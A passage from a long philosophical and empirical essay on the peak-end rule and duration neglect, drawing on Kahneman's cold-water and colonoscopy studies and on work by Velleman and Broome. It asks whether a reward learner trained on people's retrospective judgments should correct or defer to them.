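An argument from axioms is unlikely to persuade someone who cares more about endings than axioms. Kahneman (1997), in *New challenges to the rationality assumption*, distinguishes logical criteria of rationality, which concern whether preferences are consistent with each other, from substantive ones, which independently evaluate the outcomes of decisions. Someone who always follows the peak-end rule can meet the basic logical criteria, since ranking every episode by one score never leads to circular preferences. Kahneman (1999), in *Objective happiness*, is making a substantive criticism when he calls some of the resulting preferences absurd. The cold-water experiment offers some evidence that people would reject the preference by their own standards.

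After choosing which trial to repeat, the students compared the two trials on scales from −5 to +5. On average, they rated the longer trial as causing less overall discomfort (by 0.91 points), easier to cope with (by 1.12) and less cold at its most extreme moment (by 0.91). Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues call these judgments simply wrong, because the longer trial contained all the pain of the shorter one plus more. If the students' choice of trial depended on a false belief, it was a mistake even by their own standards.

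However, a student who understood "overall discomfort" as average intensity was not wrong, because for most students the last 30 seconds lowered the average. The belief about coldness is harder to excuse, since both trials had the same coldest temperature, but that result falls just short of statistical significance. The students also answered these questions after making their choice, so some may have been justifying it.

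A second piece of evidence comes from unpublished experiments that Kahneman and colleagues mention. People who saw hypothetical profiles of a long and a short trial together, and had to choose between them, almost always chose the one with less pain. Most people who judge such profiles one at a time follow the peak-end rule instead. These judgments seem inconsistent regardless of any theory of happiness.

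Seeing options together doesn't automatically improve a judgment, though. Ariely and Loewenstein describe a study in which people set salaries for two job candidates. People offered more to the candidate with better grades when they saw the two separately, but more to the one with more programming experience when they saw them side by side. Neither answer is obviously right. Similarly, a chart might exaggerate the importance of duration, or having lived through both trials might be better information than seeing them drawn.

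The chart of the cold-water trials shows that one trial is the other with extra pain at the end, but people don't reliably notice this kind of overlap when they experience it. In a later experiment that Kahneman and colleagues describe, people heard pairs of unpleasant sounds in immediate succession and chose which to hear again. In one pair, the first sound lasted ten seconds at 78 decibels, and the second was the same sound followed by four seconds at 66 decibels. People tended to prefer the longer sound in such pairs, and this didn't change over ten decisions, five of which were between a long and a short sound.

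Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues also believe that if the experimenter had offered the students a dry towel after 60 seconds in the cold water, even those who chose to repeat the longer trial would have taken it rather than stay in while the water warmed. They didn't test this, but it is very plausible. All the students took their hands out quickly when allowed to, and none described the last part of the longer trial as pleasant. The students also felt more intense relief after the shorter trial, so they can't have chosen the longer one for the pleasure of stopping.

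Even if the students would have taken a towel and stopped early, that wouldn't prove they were wrong to choose the longer trial later. People at the dentist often want to stop and are glad afterwards that they didn't. But they can say what they gained by staying, and the students mentioned no advantage that made the extra pain worthwhile. A better memory might be such an advantage, though whether it is worth some pain is a separate question. Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues think the students weren't accepting more pain for a better memory. They think the students relied on memory to judge which trial had been less unpleasant, as people do in most choices, and that their memories were misleading.

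This seems the best argument that the choice was an error, but it depends on what people use their memories for. Someone who knowingly accepts extra pain to remember an episode more fondly isn't making the same mistake.

### Where the judgment comes from

Kahneman and colleagues also explain why memory would be bad at adding up experience. Pain makes an animal stop doing something harmful, such as putting weight on a wounded foot, while the memory of pain leads it to avoid the situation in future. Natural selection favours survival and reproduction, which don't require an accurate total of past suffering. In a 1954 experiment, rats' fear after repeated electric shocks depended on how strong the shocks were but not on how long they lasted.

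This evolutionary origin discredits peak-end judgments if they are supposed to be estimates of total pain. An estimate that would be the same after a minute or an hour is poor evidence of the total, and the evolutionary story makes it unsurprising that people rely on such estimates anyway. But if the peak and the end are what matter in an episode, people remember them rather well, whatever memory evolved to do. Pain has an evolutionary origin too, and few people conclude that it doesn't matter how much something hurts. So the evolutionary story can explain why people make peak-end judgments, but we need some other reason to call those judgments errors.

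Leaving duration out of a memory may be useful. Ariely and Loewenstein point out that someone who remembers only how pleasant a place was can take the length of the next visit into account when planning it. If the memory combined pleasantness and duration, the person would first have to separate them. Ratings that included duration would also be awkward. If a score of 100 had to cover a 90-year lifetime, even a perfect day could score only about 0.003.

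On this view, people make the error when they choose. A two-hour dental procedure is clearly worse than a similar ten-minute one, and Ariely and Loewenstein say that a person who ignored such differences would lead a much worse life. Their argument justifies a labeller rating a procedure by its intensity, but not a system interpreting that rating as a total, or anyone ignoring duration when choosing. It also doesn't fully justify giving endings extra weight. If it rained for the last two days of a trip, a future visitor can't expect the same pattern, so a useful recommendation wouldn't depend on the order of the weather.

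Veselý, Todorov and colleagues found in *Trace-Mediated Peak Bias* (2026) that machines can develop a similar bias. They studied how a small neural network learns to predict the total reward of two ten-step paths. The steady path gives a reward of 2 at every step. The other gives 10 at the third step, 6 at the last and nothing at the rest. The steady path is better because its rewards total 20, compared with 16 for the other path. After discounting, the totals are about 16.05 and 12.81.

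The network learned with an *eligibility trace*, which passes credit for a reward back to earlier steps. A setting called λ, between 0 and 1, determines how far back the credit reaches. When λ was between about 0.15 and 0.5, the network rated the path with the peak higher than the steady path. Veselý and colleagues explain that one large reward causes a large prediction error, which changes weights the network also uses for other predictions. The bias disappeared with RMSprop, a training method that scales down unusually large updates.

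They suggest that human peak-end effects might arise in a similar way. That is a lot to infer from one small artificial task without human data. They also didn't vary the final reward separately from the peak, so the experiment provides little evidence about endings. And it's hard to see how this kind of learning could explain why people follow the peak-end rule when they only read a series of discomfort ratings.

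The network's preference was an error because the researchers had defined its task as predicting the discounted sum. Whether the sum is also the goal for people is disputed, so the resemblance doesn't show that they are wrong too. The result does suggest that a system might correct the labels properly and then reintroduce a peak bias while learning to predict the corrected rewards.

### Order and timing

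Mitrouchev considers two assumptions behind the theorem especially doubtful. The first is *separability*, which the third axiom implies. It means that how much one part of an episode contributes doesn't depend on the parts around it, so order doesn't matter. His counterexample is a man who plays football and drinks a beer. If he plays first, the match is worth 6 to him and the beer 7, for a total of 13. If he drinks first, the beer is worth 5 and the match −3, because he is running on a full stomach, for a total of 2.

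Mitrouchev's example shows that the order of events matters, which Kahneman and colleagues accept. They note that a strenuous walk is less appealing after a morning of tennis than after a morning at the computer. But their axiom concerns the order of feelings. Changing the order of the events in Mitrouchev's example also changes how each event feels, so the example compares two different sets of feelings. A counterexample to the axiom would need a 6 followed by a 7 to be better or worse than a 7 followed by a 6, even when the numbers already include all the anticipation, relief and disappointment.

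Mitrouchev reports a thought experiment by Kahneman in which someone wins $500, then wins $10,000, and then dies suddenly. The order of the prizes matters because the smaller one is more enjoyable if it comes first. But if we know only that the person had two pleasures of certain strengths just before dying, Kahneman sees no compelling reason to care which came first. Mitrouchev doesn't see what the death adds to the argument. Presumably it rules out later effects that could favor one order.

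This reply protects the theorem but makes it harder to apply. A reward learner usually observes events and states, not feelings. If it gives a beer the same reward before and after the match, it assumes that events are separable, which Kahneman and colleagues themselves call unreasonable. In the patient's case, a discomfort rating of 4 after an 8 may already include her relief, but if the learner sees only what the doctor is doing, its rewards have to depend on what happened before. Someone can also reject separability for feelings themselves by holding that an improving life is better than a declining one with the same moments. The football example doesn't address that objection.

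The second doubtful assumption is *time neutrality*, which means that a moment counts equally whenever it occurs. Mitrouchev imagines someone who dislikes getting up for work and enjoys playing with his cat in the evening, and who simply gives more weight to the evening. The philosopher Derek Parfit, whom Mitrouchev discusses, thought such a preference needs a reason. Parfit described a man who cares about all his future pain except pain he will feel on a Tuesday, so he would choose agony on Tuesday over a much milder pain on Wednesday. Parfit thought this was irrational, because the day of the week is no reason to care less about a pain.

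Giving extra weight to the last moment of an episode can seem as arbitrary as weighting a moment by whether it falls on a Tuesday. But Parfit allowed that a person can have good reasons to accept the worse of two pains, such as becoming tougher or gaining wisdom. Similarly, an ending could matter because it shows how things turned out, or because people remember it longer. The charge of arbitrariness therefore applies only to someone who can't say why endings matter.

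Kahneman and colleagues' theorem assumes time neutrality, so a designer who relies on it to justify correcting the labels can't also discount the patient's later pain just because it is later. A discount factor of 0.9 per step, for example, would violate this assumption by counting a pain ten steps away as only about 35% of the same pain now.

### The separate value judgment

The second premise, that how an outcome feels is the right measure of how good it is, doesn't follow from any of the axioms. Kahneman and colleagues say their analysis applies only where a "separate value judgment" makes experience a relevant criterion. They say such cases certainly exist but don't include all human outcomes. Read (2024), in *Back to Kahneman*, provisionally concludes that there may be very few.

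Read proposes two conditions. The first, *comprehensiveness*, requires the measurement to capture everything relevant about how a moment feels. A colonoscopy patient's pain ratings would miss any fear, hope or curiosity she also feels. The second, *personal independence*, requires the episode to contribute the same amount to a life whatever else that life contains. Colonoscopies seem to fail this condition too. Kahneman and colleagues report that Redelmeier and Kahneman lengthened the procedure by about a minute for half of 682 patients, to test whether a better memory of it would make patients more willing to return for another. If it does, the extra minute could affect their health years later. Extending the measurement to cover such effects may mean measuring a whole life.

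Even a complete measurement might leave out something important. Read gives the example of Vincent van Gogh, who may have preferred his unhappy life of struggle to a happier but unremarkable one. Kahneman himself later became convinced that people want to be satisfied with their lives more than they want to be happy from moment to moment, as he said in a 2018 interview that Mitrouchev quotes. In *Happiness fast and slow?*, Frijters describes this later view as the idea that the story people tell of their lives is what matters. This casts doubt on the second premise as a general account of what people want. It doesn't affect the theorem, which only describes how to combine feelings where feelings are the criterion.

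A defender of correction can reply that Read asks for more than some comparisons need. We can compare 2-5-8-4 with 2-5-8 without measuring everything that matters in a procedure or a life. The first three moments are the same, so their value cancels out, leaving only the extra moment of discomfort and its effects. If that moment has no useful effects and the patient doesn't value it for its own sake, the longer procedure is worse. The cold-water trials come close to this case, except that the better memory may have some value. Read's conditions are harder to meet when two episodes have less in common.

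Other comparisons require more assumptions. The patient labels 8-5-2 as better than 2-2-8, and neither procedure contains the other. To call that preference a mistake, we have to assume that order doesn't matter. Then we can rearrange 8-5-2 as 2-5-8, which is worse than 2-2-8 at its middle moment and the same elsewhere. To say whether one step at 8 is better than five at 4, we also need to know how intensity trades off against time. A correcting learner uses its sum for all of these comparisons, but the case that people are mistaken is strong only when one episode is the other with pain added for no benefit.

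## The case that peak-end judgments express what people value

A better memory could make some extra pain worthwhile. Defenders of peak-end judgments can also argue that the order of events affects how well an episode goes, or that nobody is better placed than the person herself to judge what she went through. Someone could accept any one of these arguments and reject the others, and none of them directly implies that we should maximise the peak-end average.

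### Memories are experiences too

In a 2010 TED talk, Kahneman retold a story from a man in one of his audiences, who had been listening to a recording of a symphony that was glorious until a dreadful screech at the very end. People often say that such an ending ruins the whole experience. Kahneman and Riis discuss a similar case in their 2005 chapter *Living, and thinking about it*, and reply that the screech ruins only the memory, because a bad ending can't undo the half hour of music the listener has already enjoyed.

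The listener's verdict is wrong as a measurement of that half hour, but remembering is also an experience. If he winces whenever he thinks of the symphony, each wince is another unpleasant moment. He may avoid the piece for years and miss performances he would have loved. Or he may enjoy telling the story of the bad ending, which would give him some good moments. Adding up only his experiences during the recording leaves out all these later effects.

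Kahneman wrote in 1999 that the pleasures and pains of remembering "must surely be counted" (quoted in Shardlow, Lee and colleagues, 2025, *Discounting past experience and the utility of memory*). He and his colleagues also allow that a safari in Kenya and the slide shows and storytelling that follow it can count as a single outcome.

Economists have built this idea into models of spending. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Samuelson (2016), in *Memorable Consumption*, consider a young couple who spend a quarter of their combined annual income on their wedding. Standard models predict that people will spread their consumption evenly over time, so this looks like a mistake. It makes more sense if the couple expect to enjoy the photographs and stories for decades. In the model, a person consumes an ordinary good $x$ and a memorable good $y$ in each period, and maximises

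$$U = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \delta^t \left[ u(x_t, y_t) + v_t(y_0, \dots, y_t) \right].$$

Here $u$ is her enjoyment of what she consumes now, $v_t$ is the effect in period $t$ of all her memorable consumption so far, and $\delta$ discounts later periods. Only consumption well above what she is used to creates lasting memories.

In *Time for Memorable Consumption*, Minardi and Savochkin (2023) derive a model of this kind from axioms about preferences and report that it can accommodate the peak-end rule and duration neglect. A person's memories can therefore follow the peak-end rule while she maximises a sum that grows by one item each time she remembers the episode.

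Suppose that remembering a procedure lowers the total utility of the patient in the example, over the rest of her life, by $M$ times the procedure's peak-end average discomfort. The shorter procedure, 2-5-8, is then worth $-15 - 8M$, and the longer one, 2-5-8-4, $-19 - 6M$. The longer one is better if $M$ is greater than 2. The table shows the change in value when an agent adds moments at discomfort 4 after 2-5-8.

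| Extra moments at 4 | Sum without memories | Sum with memories, $M = 1$ | Sum with memories, $M = 3$ | Peak-end average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | −2 | +2 | +2 |
| 2 | −8 | −6 | −2 | +2 |
| 10 | −40 | −38 | −34 | +2 |

Even a patient whose memories affect her a great deal should get only one extra moment, because a second adds discomfort without improving the memory. Two additional moments at 8 also make 2-5-8-8-8-4 worse than 2-5-8-4 by 16, whatever the value of $M$, although both sequences have the same peak-end average. Maximising the peak-end average alone amounts to assuming that $M$ is so large that the procedure itself no longer matters.

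At $M = 2$, remembering the shorter procedure adds 16 units of discomfort, more than the 15 units in the procedure itself. Memory could outweigh the original experience for a traumatic birth or, in the case of pleasure, a wedding, but that is hard to believe about a minute in cold water. A designer also can't infer $M$ from the labels, because they show how the patient judges an episode in memory but not how often she will think about it or how much it will bother her when she does.

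Shardlow and colleagues asked people to weigh remembering pain directly against feeling it. Their 325 participants imagined having a disease that takes two forms. One requires an hour of intensely painful radiation, which the patient remembers after a night's sleep. The other requires ten hours of it, which the patient never remembers. Both treatments always work. Some participants imagined that the treatment was still to come, and others that it had just ended and they didn't yet know which one they had received.

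Only 12% preferred the ten forgotten hours when the treatment was still to come, compared with 34% when it was over. If people cared only about their memories, they should all have preferred the ten hours, and if they didn't care about memories at all, they should all have preferred the single hour. The answers suggest that most people care about the pain itself and that a substantial minority give the memory a lot of weight. However, participants only imagined the pain, and they couldn't say they were indifferent. Some may also have rejected the ten hours of future treatment because they would dread it more.

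This difference between past and future matters for reward learning because people usually label an episode after it ends. By then the pain is over but they have yet to live with the memory, so they may give the pain less weight than they would have beforehand. An agent uses their labels to plan future episodes. A patient who labels a finished procedure mostly by what she will remember may not want the next one planned that way.

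### The order of events

The listener could also say that a symphony builds towards its ending, so a screech there does more damage than one between movements. Some philosophers similarly claim that, roughly, a life is better if the person's well-being rises over time than if it falls. Dorsey (2015) calls this the "shape of a life hypothesis" in *The Significance of a Life's Shape*.

Velleman (1991), in *Well-Being and Time*, compares two lives. One starts with a deprived childhood and a troubled youth, and ends with success in middle age and a peaceful retirement. The other starts with a blissful childhood and early triumphs, and ends in disaster and misery. We can suppose that each moment in one life matches a moment of equal well-being in the other, so both lives have the same total. Velleman thinks most people would still judge the improving life better.

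Velleman thinks the order of events matters because later events change the meaning of earlier ones, not because later moments count for more. He suspects that a politician who knew only that he would have ten successful years wouldn't care whether they came in his thirties or his fifties. The politician would care if he learned that the later success would follow a long rise and the earlier one would come just before a downfall. An election victory after years of struggle shows that the struggle was worthwhile. A lottery win that lets him retire might make him just as happy, but it leaves the struggle pointless.

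Velleman makes the same point about marriage. Ten troubled years of marriage may lead to happiness in that marriage, or they may end in divorce and a happy second marriage. Even if the two lives were equally good day by day, someone could reasonably prefer the one in which the bad years contributed to the later happiness.

If Velleman is right, neither a sum nor a peak-end average can capture the value of a life. He argues that no calculation based on the amounts and order of momentary well-being can capture it, because the election and the lottery win could produce the same numbers in the same order. A system that maximised the peak-end average would treat the two as equally good. It would also score a pleasant final moment the same whether or not that moment had anything to do with what came before.

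*A new well-being atomism* defends the opposite view, that the value of a life depends only on the value of its moments, and argues that this view can account for what critics say it leaves out. For example, the moment of winning an election might be worth more because of the struggle before it. A designer who accepted this could still assign a reward to each moment, but the reward would have to depend on the person's history. This dependence on history wouldn't justify ignoring every moment except the worst and the last.

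A different explanation of why improvement matters fits short episodes better. According to the *loss/gain account*, losing well-being is bad in itself and gaining it is good in itself, in addition to the value of the moments before and after. This is true even if the change has no meaning. In a 1991 experiment by Ross and Simonson, 73% of people said they would be happier losing $15 and then winning $85 than winning $85 and then losing $15. The final balance is the same either way, and neither order has much of a story.

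To apply this account to the patient, suppose that each change in her discomfort counts in proportion to its size, with a weight $g$. Her utility falls from −2 to −8 during 2-5-8, a net change of −6. The extra moment in 2-5-8-4 brings it back up to −4, for a net change of −2. The values of the two procedures are therefore

$$-15 - 6g \quad \text{and} \quad -19 - 2g,$$

and the longer one is better if $g$ is greater than 1. This would make the patient's preference reasonable, provided that she cares more about a change of one unit than about a whole moment spent one unit worse off.

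However, the result depends on leaving out the moments just before and after the procedure. If the patient starts at zero discomfort and returns to zero when it ends, she loses 8 and regains 8 in both cases, though the relief comes in two steps in the longer procedure. Both procedures then have the same gains and losses, so the longer one is worse by the 4 units of discomfort it adds, even if losses count for more than gains. The loss/gain account supports the peak-end judgment here only if her relief when the doctor stops doesn't count.

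Velleman's reasons don't apply to the cold-water experiment either. The water is a bit less cold in the last half minute, but this isn't a reward for enduring the first minute, and the student learns nothing about the first minute from it. Philosophers disagree about whether improvement without this kind of meaning makes a life better, so defending the student's choice requires the more controversial claim that improvement is good by itself.

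Some short episodes have the kind of structure that interests Velleman. In a tutoring session, a student may be confused for twenty minutes and then understand the proof, or may understand it at first and end up confused. Most people would rate the first session higher, both because it ended more pleasantly and because the confusion was part of how the student came to understand. If the tutor instead gives up and tells a good joke, the session may end just as pleasantly, but the confusion won't have helped the student understand the proof. A peak-end average of the student's mood would not distinguish these two endings, so a reward learner would also need to know what happened in the session.

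### The James Dean effect

The strongest evidence that people care about how whole lives end comes from *End Effects of Rated Life Quality*, by Diener, Wirtz and Oishi. They found that people rated a wonderful life that ended abruptly higher than the same life with some mildly pleasant years added. They call this the *James Dean effect*, after the film star who died at 24. People also rated a terrible life higher when some moderately bad years were added. They call this the *Alexander Solzhenitsyn effect*, after the Russian novelist who survived the Soviet labour camps.

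People who rate lives this way might be judging how well-being changes over a life. Someone who dies at their happiest avoids a decline, and a terrible life that becomes less terrible has at least improved. Velleman's argument allows for such judgments, and it seems wrong to dismiss them just because they conflict with the sum of momentary well-being.

Other results from the same research are much harder to defend. Margin Notes' *Life as a Story*, a summary of a chapter in Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, describes how people rated the life of a fictional woman called Jen. People rated her very happy life as equally desirable whether it lasted 30 years or 60. When the description added five "slightly happy" years, people rated her life lower, even for total happiness.

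Suppose a very happy year is worth 9 and a slightly happy one 6. Thirty very happy years total 270. Adding five slightly happy years raises the total to 300 but lowers the average from 9 to about 8.6 and the peak-end average from 9 to 7.5. Sixty very happy years, without the slightly happy ones, total 540, and both averages stay at 9. So people may have been averaging over the years when they rated Jen's life, with or without giving extra weight to its ending.

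The lower rating of total happiness can't be a judgment about the shape of her life, because adding happy years can't make the total smaller. People either misjudged the total or took the question to be about something else. A life of 30 very happy years also has the same shape as a life of 60, with half as many good years. Defending indifference between them requires arguing that 30 extra years of great happiness are worth nothing to Jen, and neither Velleman nor the loss/gain account gives any reason to think so.

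Diener, Wirtz and Oishi recognise that many people who rate the short, wonderful life more highly would choose to live on if they were in that position. Reading about a life is a different task from deciding whether to continue one. The raters may have been judging how good the life was as a story rather than how good it was for the person living it.

*Posthumous events affect rated quality and happiness of lives*, a follow-up study, varied what happened after someone's death. This changed people's ratings of both the quality of the life and its happiness. The change in quality is easy to defend on Velleman's view, since a discovery that saves thousands of people after the scientist's death may show that her work wasn't wasted. But events after her death can't have made her feel any happier while she was alive. If "happiness" meant how she felt, the raters were letting an irrelevant ending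 influence their answers.

The evidence from whole lives gives some support to caring about endings but very little to neglecting duration. The peak-end rule combines the two, so a designer can't defend the whole rule by showing that people have good reasons to care about endings.

### The person's own verdict

A patient who underwent a procedure knows things about it that no observer does. If she thinks it over and says that a longer procedure was better than a shorter one, it seems presumptuous for a designer to tell her she is wrong. The philosopher Stephanie Beardman argued that the experiments don't show such preferences to be irrational. *Our choice between actual and remembered pain and our flawed preferences* (2000) agrees with her and suggests that preferring a milder peak and ending may make biological sense.

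The argument from a person's authority over her own experience applies only when she is labeling that experience. A physician who rates a patient's colonoscopy, or a participant who rates Jen's life, has no special claim to know how good it was for someone else. The argument also supports deferring to what the person would say after thinking it over, which her label may not express. The contractors in the experiments by Christiano and colleagues spent only a few seconds on each comparison.

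Another problem is that a person who looks back on an episode judges the whole from the few parts she remembers. Kahneman and Riis mention an estimate that a psychological moment lasts up to three seconds, which gives her about 20,000 moments in a waking day and more than 500 million in a 70-year life. She forgets almost all of them. This is a reason to hesitate before accepting her judgment of the episode, even if it is sincere.

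The patient may remember the middle of the procedure perfectly well and not care about it, in which case her judgment leaves out nothing that matters to her. One way to find out is to show her the complete record of her discomfort, explain that one procedure lasted longer, and ask again. If she still prefers the longer one, that preference deserves much more weight than the original label. But many patients would probably change their minds, since people agree that duration matters once someone points it out.

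People follow their memories when they decide what to repeat. Kahneman and Riis describe a study of holidays in which recalled enjoyment predicted whether people wanted to take the same kind of holiday again, while the enjoyment they reported during it did not. The Association for Psychological Science's *Memory Vs. Experience* reports a lecture in which Kahneman said that remembered utility is the only thing people can learn to maximise from personal experience. This explains why people rely so heavily on memory when they choose, but it doesn't show that they should. A person who had reliable records of how her holidays felt might want to use those as well.

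### How Kahneman changed his mind

In the 1990s, Kahneman thought that the quality of a person's moments was what counted, and that her overall judgment of her life was an unreliable estimate of that quality. In a 2011 interview with Sam Harris, quoted in The Dish's *The Story Of Happiness* (2011), he called this his "unitary view" and said he had concluded that it wasn't tenable.

Part of the change seems to have come from data that surprised him. He and his colleagues had expected people's circumstances to show up more clearly in their feelings than in their satisfaction. In a passage that Overcoming Bias quotes, he writes that they "had simply been wrong." He reports that groups of teachers differed more in how satisfied they were with their work than in how they felt while doing it, and that differences in income, education and marital status also showed up more in satisfaction than in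 feelings.

Kahneman and Riis report a similar pattern from a 2004 study by Kahneman and other colleagues. In it, 1,018 working women in Texas reconstructed the previous day episode by episode and rated how they had felt in each. Income correlated at 0.20 with life satisfaction but only 0.05 with enjoyment over the day. Divorced women were slightly less satisfied with their lives than married women but reported slightly better moods. If satisfaction were just a poor measurement of mood, it would be odd for the two to differ so systematically.

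Kahneman had abandoned his earlier position by the time he and Riis wrote their chapter. They say that people's evaluations of their lives matter in their own right, because they influence decisions and people "care deeply about the narrative of their life", but that nobody should rely on those evaluations alone when they misrepresent how people feel. They propose measuring experience and evaluation separately, and leave open which determines well-being when the two conflict. Kahneman still held a mixed view of this kind in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011).

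He later put more weight on satisfaction. He told the newspaper *Haaretz* that people don't want to be happy. "They want to be satisfied with their life," he said (quoted in Conversable Economist, 2019). He made much the same claim in December 2018 on the economist Tyler Cowen's podcast, *Conversations with Tyler*.

Kahneman's late remarks don't support deferring to peak-end judgments, because they concern satisfaction with a life, which depends on what a person has achieved and whether it matches what she set out to do. A peak-end score for a medical procedure measures neither. In the chapter where they defend life evaluations, Kahneman and Riis also say that choosing the longer cold-water trial reflects "the misguided preferences of the remembering self". The two views are consistent, and I don't know of any later statement in which Kahneman withdrew his criticism of that choice.

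The claim that people want satisfaction more than happiness is about what they pursue. It shows what is good for them only if people's goals determine their well-being. That premise is respectable, and Kahneman seems to have come to accept at least part of it. But it is a reason to ask people about their goals, and most people who have a colonoscopy want it to find any disease and be over quickly.

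### Two selves or one person

Kahneman's distinction between the experiencing self and the remembering self can make the choice between correcting and deferring look like a dispute between two people. One wants less pain and the other wants a better memory, so a designer would have to side with one or find a fair compromise between them. Kahneman sometimes encouraged this reading. He wrote "I am my remembering self" (quoted in Mindset Online) and compared the experiencing self to a stranger.

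Neither self can have the interests that a dispute between them would need. Kahneman and Riis say that the experiencing self who lives each moment "barely has time to exist". A self that lasts three seconds can't want a shorter procedure. The patient wants it, after ten minutes of pain, and would like to go home. The remembering self doesn't enjoy good memories apart from experience either. When the listener winces a year later at the thought of the screech, the wince is itself a moment of experience, so it belongs to the experiencing self too.

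Velleman's account seems more accurate. He describes one person with an interest in being well off at particular moments and an interest in having a good life, which doesn't reduce to the first. These interests can conflict, as when someone gives up comfortable years to finish a difficult book. But both interests are hers, so she can have reasons for settling the conflict either way, and nobody needs to divide the benefits fairly as they might between two people.

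The experiencing self's pain is just as important even if we call that self a stranger. A patient about to have ten hours of surgery that she would never remember might feel detached from the person on the operating table, but she would still be the one in pain. Most participants in Shardlow and colleagues' study chose as if that mattered when the treatment was in the future.

Designers do better to treat moment-by-moment ratings and later judgments as two sources of evidence about one person. Ratings taken during a medical procedure are good evidence of how much it hurt and for how long. They don't show whether the patient thinks it was worth it, or whether she'd accept more pain for a better chance of finding a tumour. Her later judgment can show those things, but it is poor evidence of how long she was in pain. If she rated the last ten minutes at 4 and later calls them "nothing much",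 she may have forgotten the pain, or she may have minded it less than a 4 would normally mean. A designer who has both the rating and the later judgment can ask her which explanation is right.

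## Acting for people against their own judgment of an episode

A surgeon who has finished a painful procedure on an awake patient can take the instrument out at once or leave it in for another minute while the pain tapers off. If she waits, the patient will be in pain for longer but will probably remember the procedure as less unpleasant. Broome (1996), in *More pain or less?*, uses this case to ask whether people who act on someone's behalf should follow that person's judgment of a painful episode. Designers must answer the same question when a system plans episodes for the people whose judgments trained it.

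### The colonoscopy trial

Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, randomly assigned 682 patients in Ontario to an ordinary colonoscopy or an extended one. Staff opened a sealed envelope with the assignment only after the instrument was fully inserted, so they couldn't treat the two groups differently before then. In the extended version, the doctor let the tip of the instrument rest in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. Patients reported their pain every minute and rated the total discomfort once the sedatives had worn off.

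| Average for each group | Ordinary | Extended |
|---|---|---|
| Worst pain (0 to 10) | 8.1 | 8.0 |
| Pain in the last three minutes (0 to 10) | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Pain over the whole procedure (0 to 10) | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Length in minutes | 26.8 | 27.6 |
| Later rating of total discomfort (0 to 10) | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Patients who later had another colonoscopy | 48% | 53% |

The half-point difference in the later ratings is small but unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence about return visits is weaker, because the raw difference between 48% and 53% could easily be due to chance. It is statistically significant only after adjusting for earlier colonoscopies, the reason for the procedure and any abnormal findings, which gives an odds ratio of 1.41 (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.96). Nearly all of the increase came from patients with few medical reasons to return. Of these patients, 43% came back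 after the extended version and 32% after the ordinary one.

The extended group doesn't seem to have suffered more in total. Multiplying average pain by length gives about 97 for that group and 99 for the other, because the extended group's patients happened to report slightly less pain earlier. The later ratings also correlated more strongly with average pain (0.56) than with the worst pain (0.44) or the final pain (0.33). So the trial shows that a gentler ending improves the memory, but it doesn't clearly show people remembering more pain as less. For any single patient, though, leaving the instrument in adds discomfort, and the surgeon still has to decide whether to leave it in.

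Redelmeier and colleagues mention two reasons to improve a patient's memory of a procedure: memories inform later decisions, and bad memories are unpleasant in themselves. A repeat colonoscopy can find a cancer early, so even a surgeon who thinks the patient's judgment is mistaken might add the extra minute to get her to come back. A correcting learner could do the same if its objective covered the patient's health over the following years. But this argument relies on the weaker of the trial's two results, fails if a reminder letter would bring back as many people, and doesn't apply to the patients who had no need to return. The argument that bad memories are unpleasant in themselves has better evidence behind it, but an improvement of half a point on a ten-point scale matters only as much as the patient's later thoughts about the procedure do.

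Every patient had consented in writing to the study, but nobody told them whether the doctor had extended their procedure. The staff stayed in position and behaved as usual so that patients wouldn't notice. An experiment on memory needs this kind of secrecy. A doctor who routinely extended procedures this way would be adding discomfort for a purpose her patients knew nothing about, and the trial doesn't show whether their memories would improve as much if she explained the extension to them.

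### Pain and enjoyment

Kahneman was unwilling to recommend the extra pain, and so is Broome. Broome thinks comparing the surgeon with someone planning a concert makes the intuition easier to understand. Listeners will remember a concert more fondly if it ends soon after the best piece than if pleasant but less exciting music follows. If a listener prefers the concert to stop while it is at its best, most of us would say she should have that, even though she misses some enjoyable music.

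Broome suggests that we treat pain and enjoyment differently because pain is bad in itself. There should be as little of it as possible, whoever feels it and wherever it comes in an episode. Enjoyment is valuable because it is nice for the person who has it, so we go by how much she values it. If she would rather do without some enjoyment, nobody has a reason to insist on it.

Broome finds the same pattern in beliefs about having children. Almost everyone thinks a couple has a duty not to have a child whose life would be full of pain, but many deny that they have a duty to have a child who would have plenty of fun. He concedes that the asymmetry between pain and pleasure probably can't be worked into a coherent theory, and offers it only to explain how he and Kahneman react.

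Three philosophers doubt that there is much of a problem here. Perrett (1999), in *Preferring more pain to less*, argues that the experiments raise no serious ethical dilemma for physicians, although they may upset some of our unreflective assumptions about pain. Beardman (2000), in *The choice between current and retrospective evaluations of pain*, rejects Broome's explanation and questions the intuition itself. She offers several other interpretations of the experiments and argues that each makes a different value relevant to what the surgeon should do. Gustafson sides with her in *Our choice between actual and remembered pain and our flawed preferences* and concludes that Kahneman's question doesn't place a pressing moral demand on doctors.

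Beardman is right that the interpretation of a patient's choice matters. A patient may choose to repeat the longer episode because she enjoyed the gradual relief, because she wants a less upsetting memory, or because she is mistaken about which procedure hurt more. There is a reason to favour the extra minute in the first two cases, but not in the last.

Broome's principle counts decisively against the extra minute only when the minute improves nothing except the patient's opinion of the procedure. Pain may be bad whatever the patient thinks of it, but people regularly accept pain for the sake of other things, and whether it was worth it often depends on what they care about.

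A designer could build Broome's asymmetry into a reward learner, which would then correct judgments of suffering and defer to judgments of enjoyment. Its objective for an episode σ would look something like

$$U(\sigma) = \sum_t \min(r_t, 0) + k\,V^{+}(\sigma),$$

where the sum adds up all the unpleasant moments, $V^{+}$ is the peak-end average of the episode with every unpleasant moment counted as zero, and $k$ sets how much enjoyment weighs against suffering. After discomfort levels of 2-5-8, an agent with this objective stops the procedure. For a concert, suppose the first two pieces are worth 3 and 9 and an optional third is worth 4. The peak-end average is 9 without the third piece and 6.5 with it, so the agent ends the concert after the second. Both decisions match Broome's intuitions.

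The objective gives strange results when an episode mixes pain and pleasure. Suppose each day of a walking holiday has one hour of sore feet, worth −1, and every other hour is worth +5. A holiday of $n$ days is then worth $-n + 5k$. If $k$ is 1, a weekend is worth 3 but a week is worth −2, so the agent would cancel the week rather than book it. A larger $k$ only raises the number of days at which this happens. Because the objective accumulates suffering but not enjoyment, an episode with regular small discomforts counts as bad once it is long enough, however pleasant most of it is.

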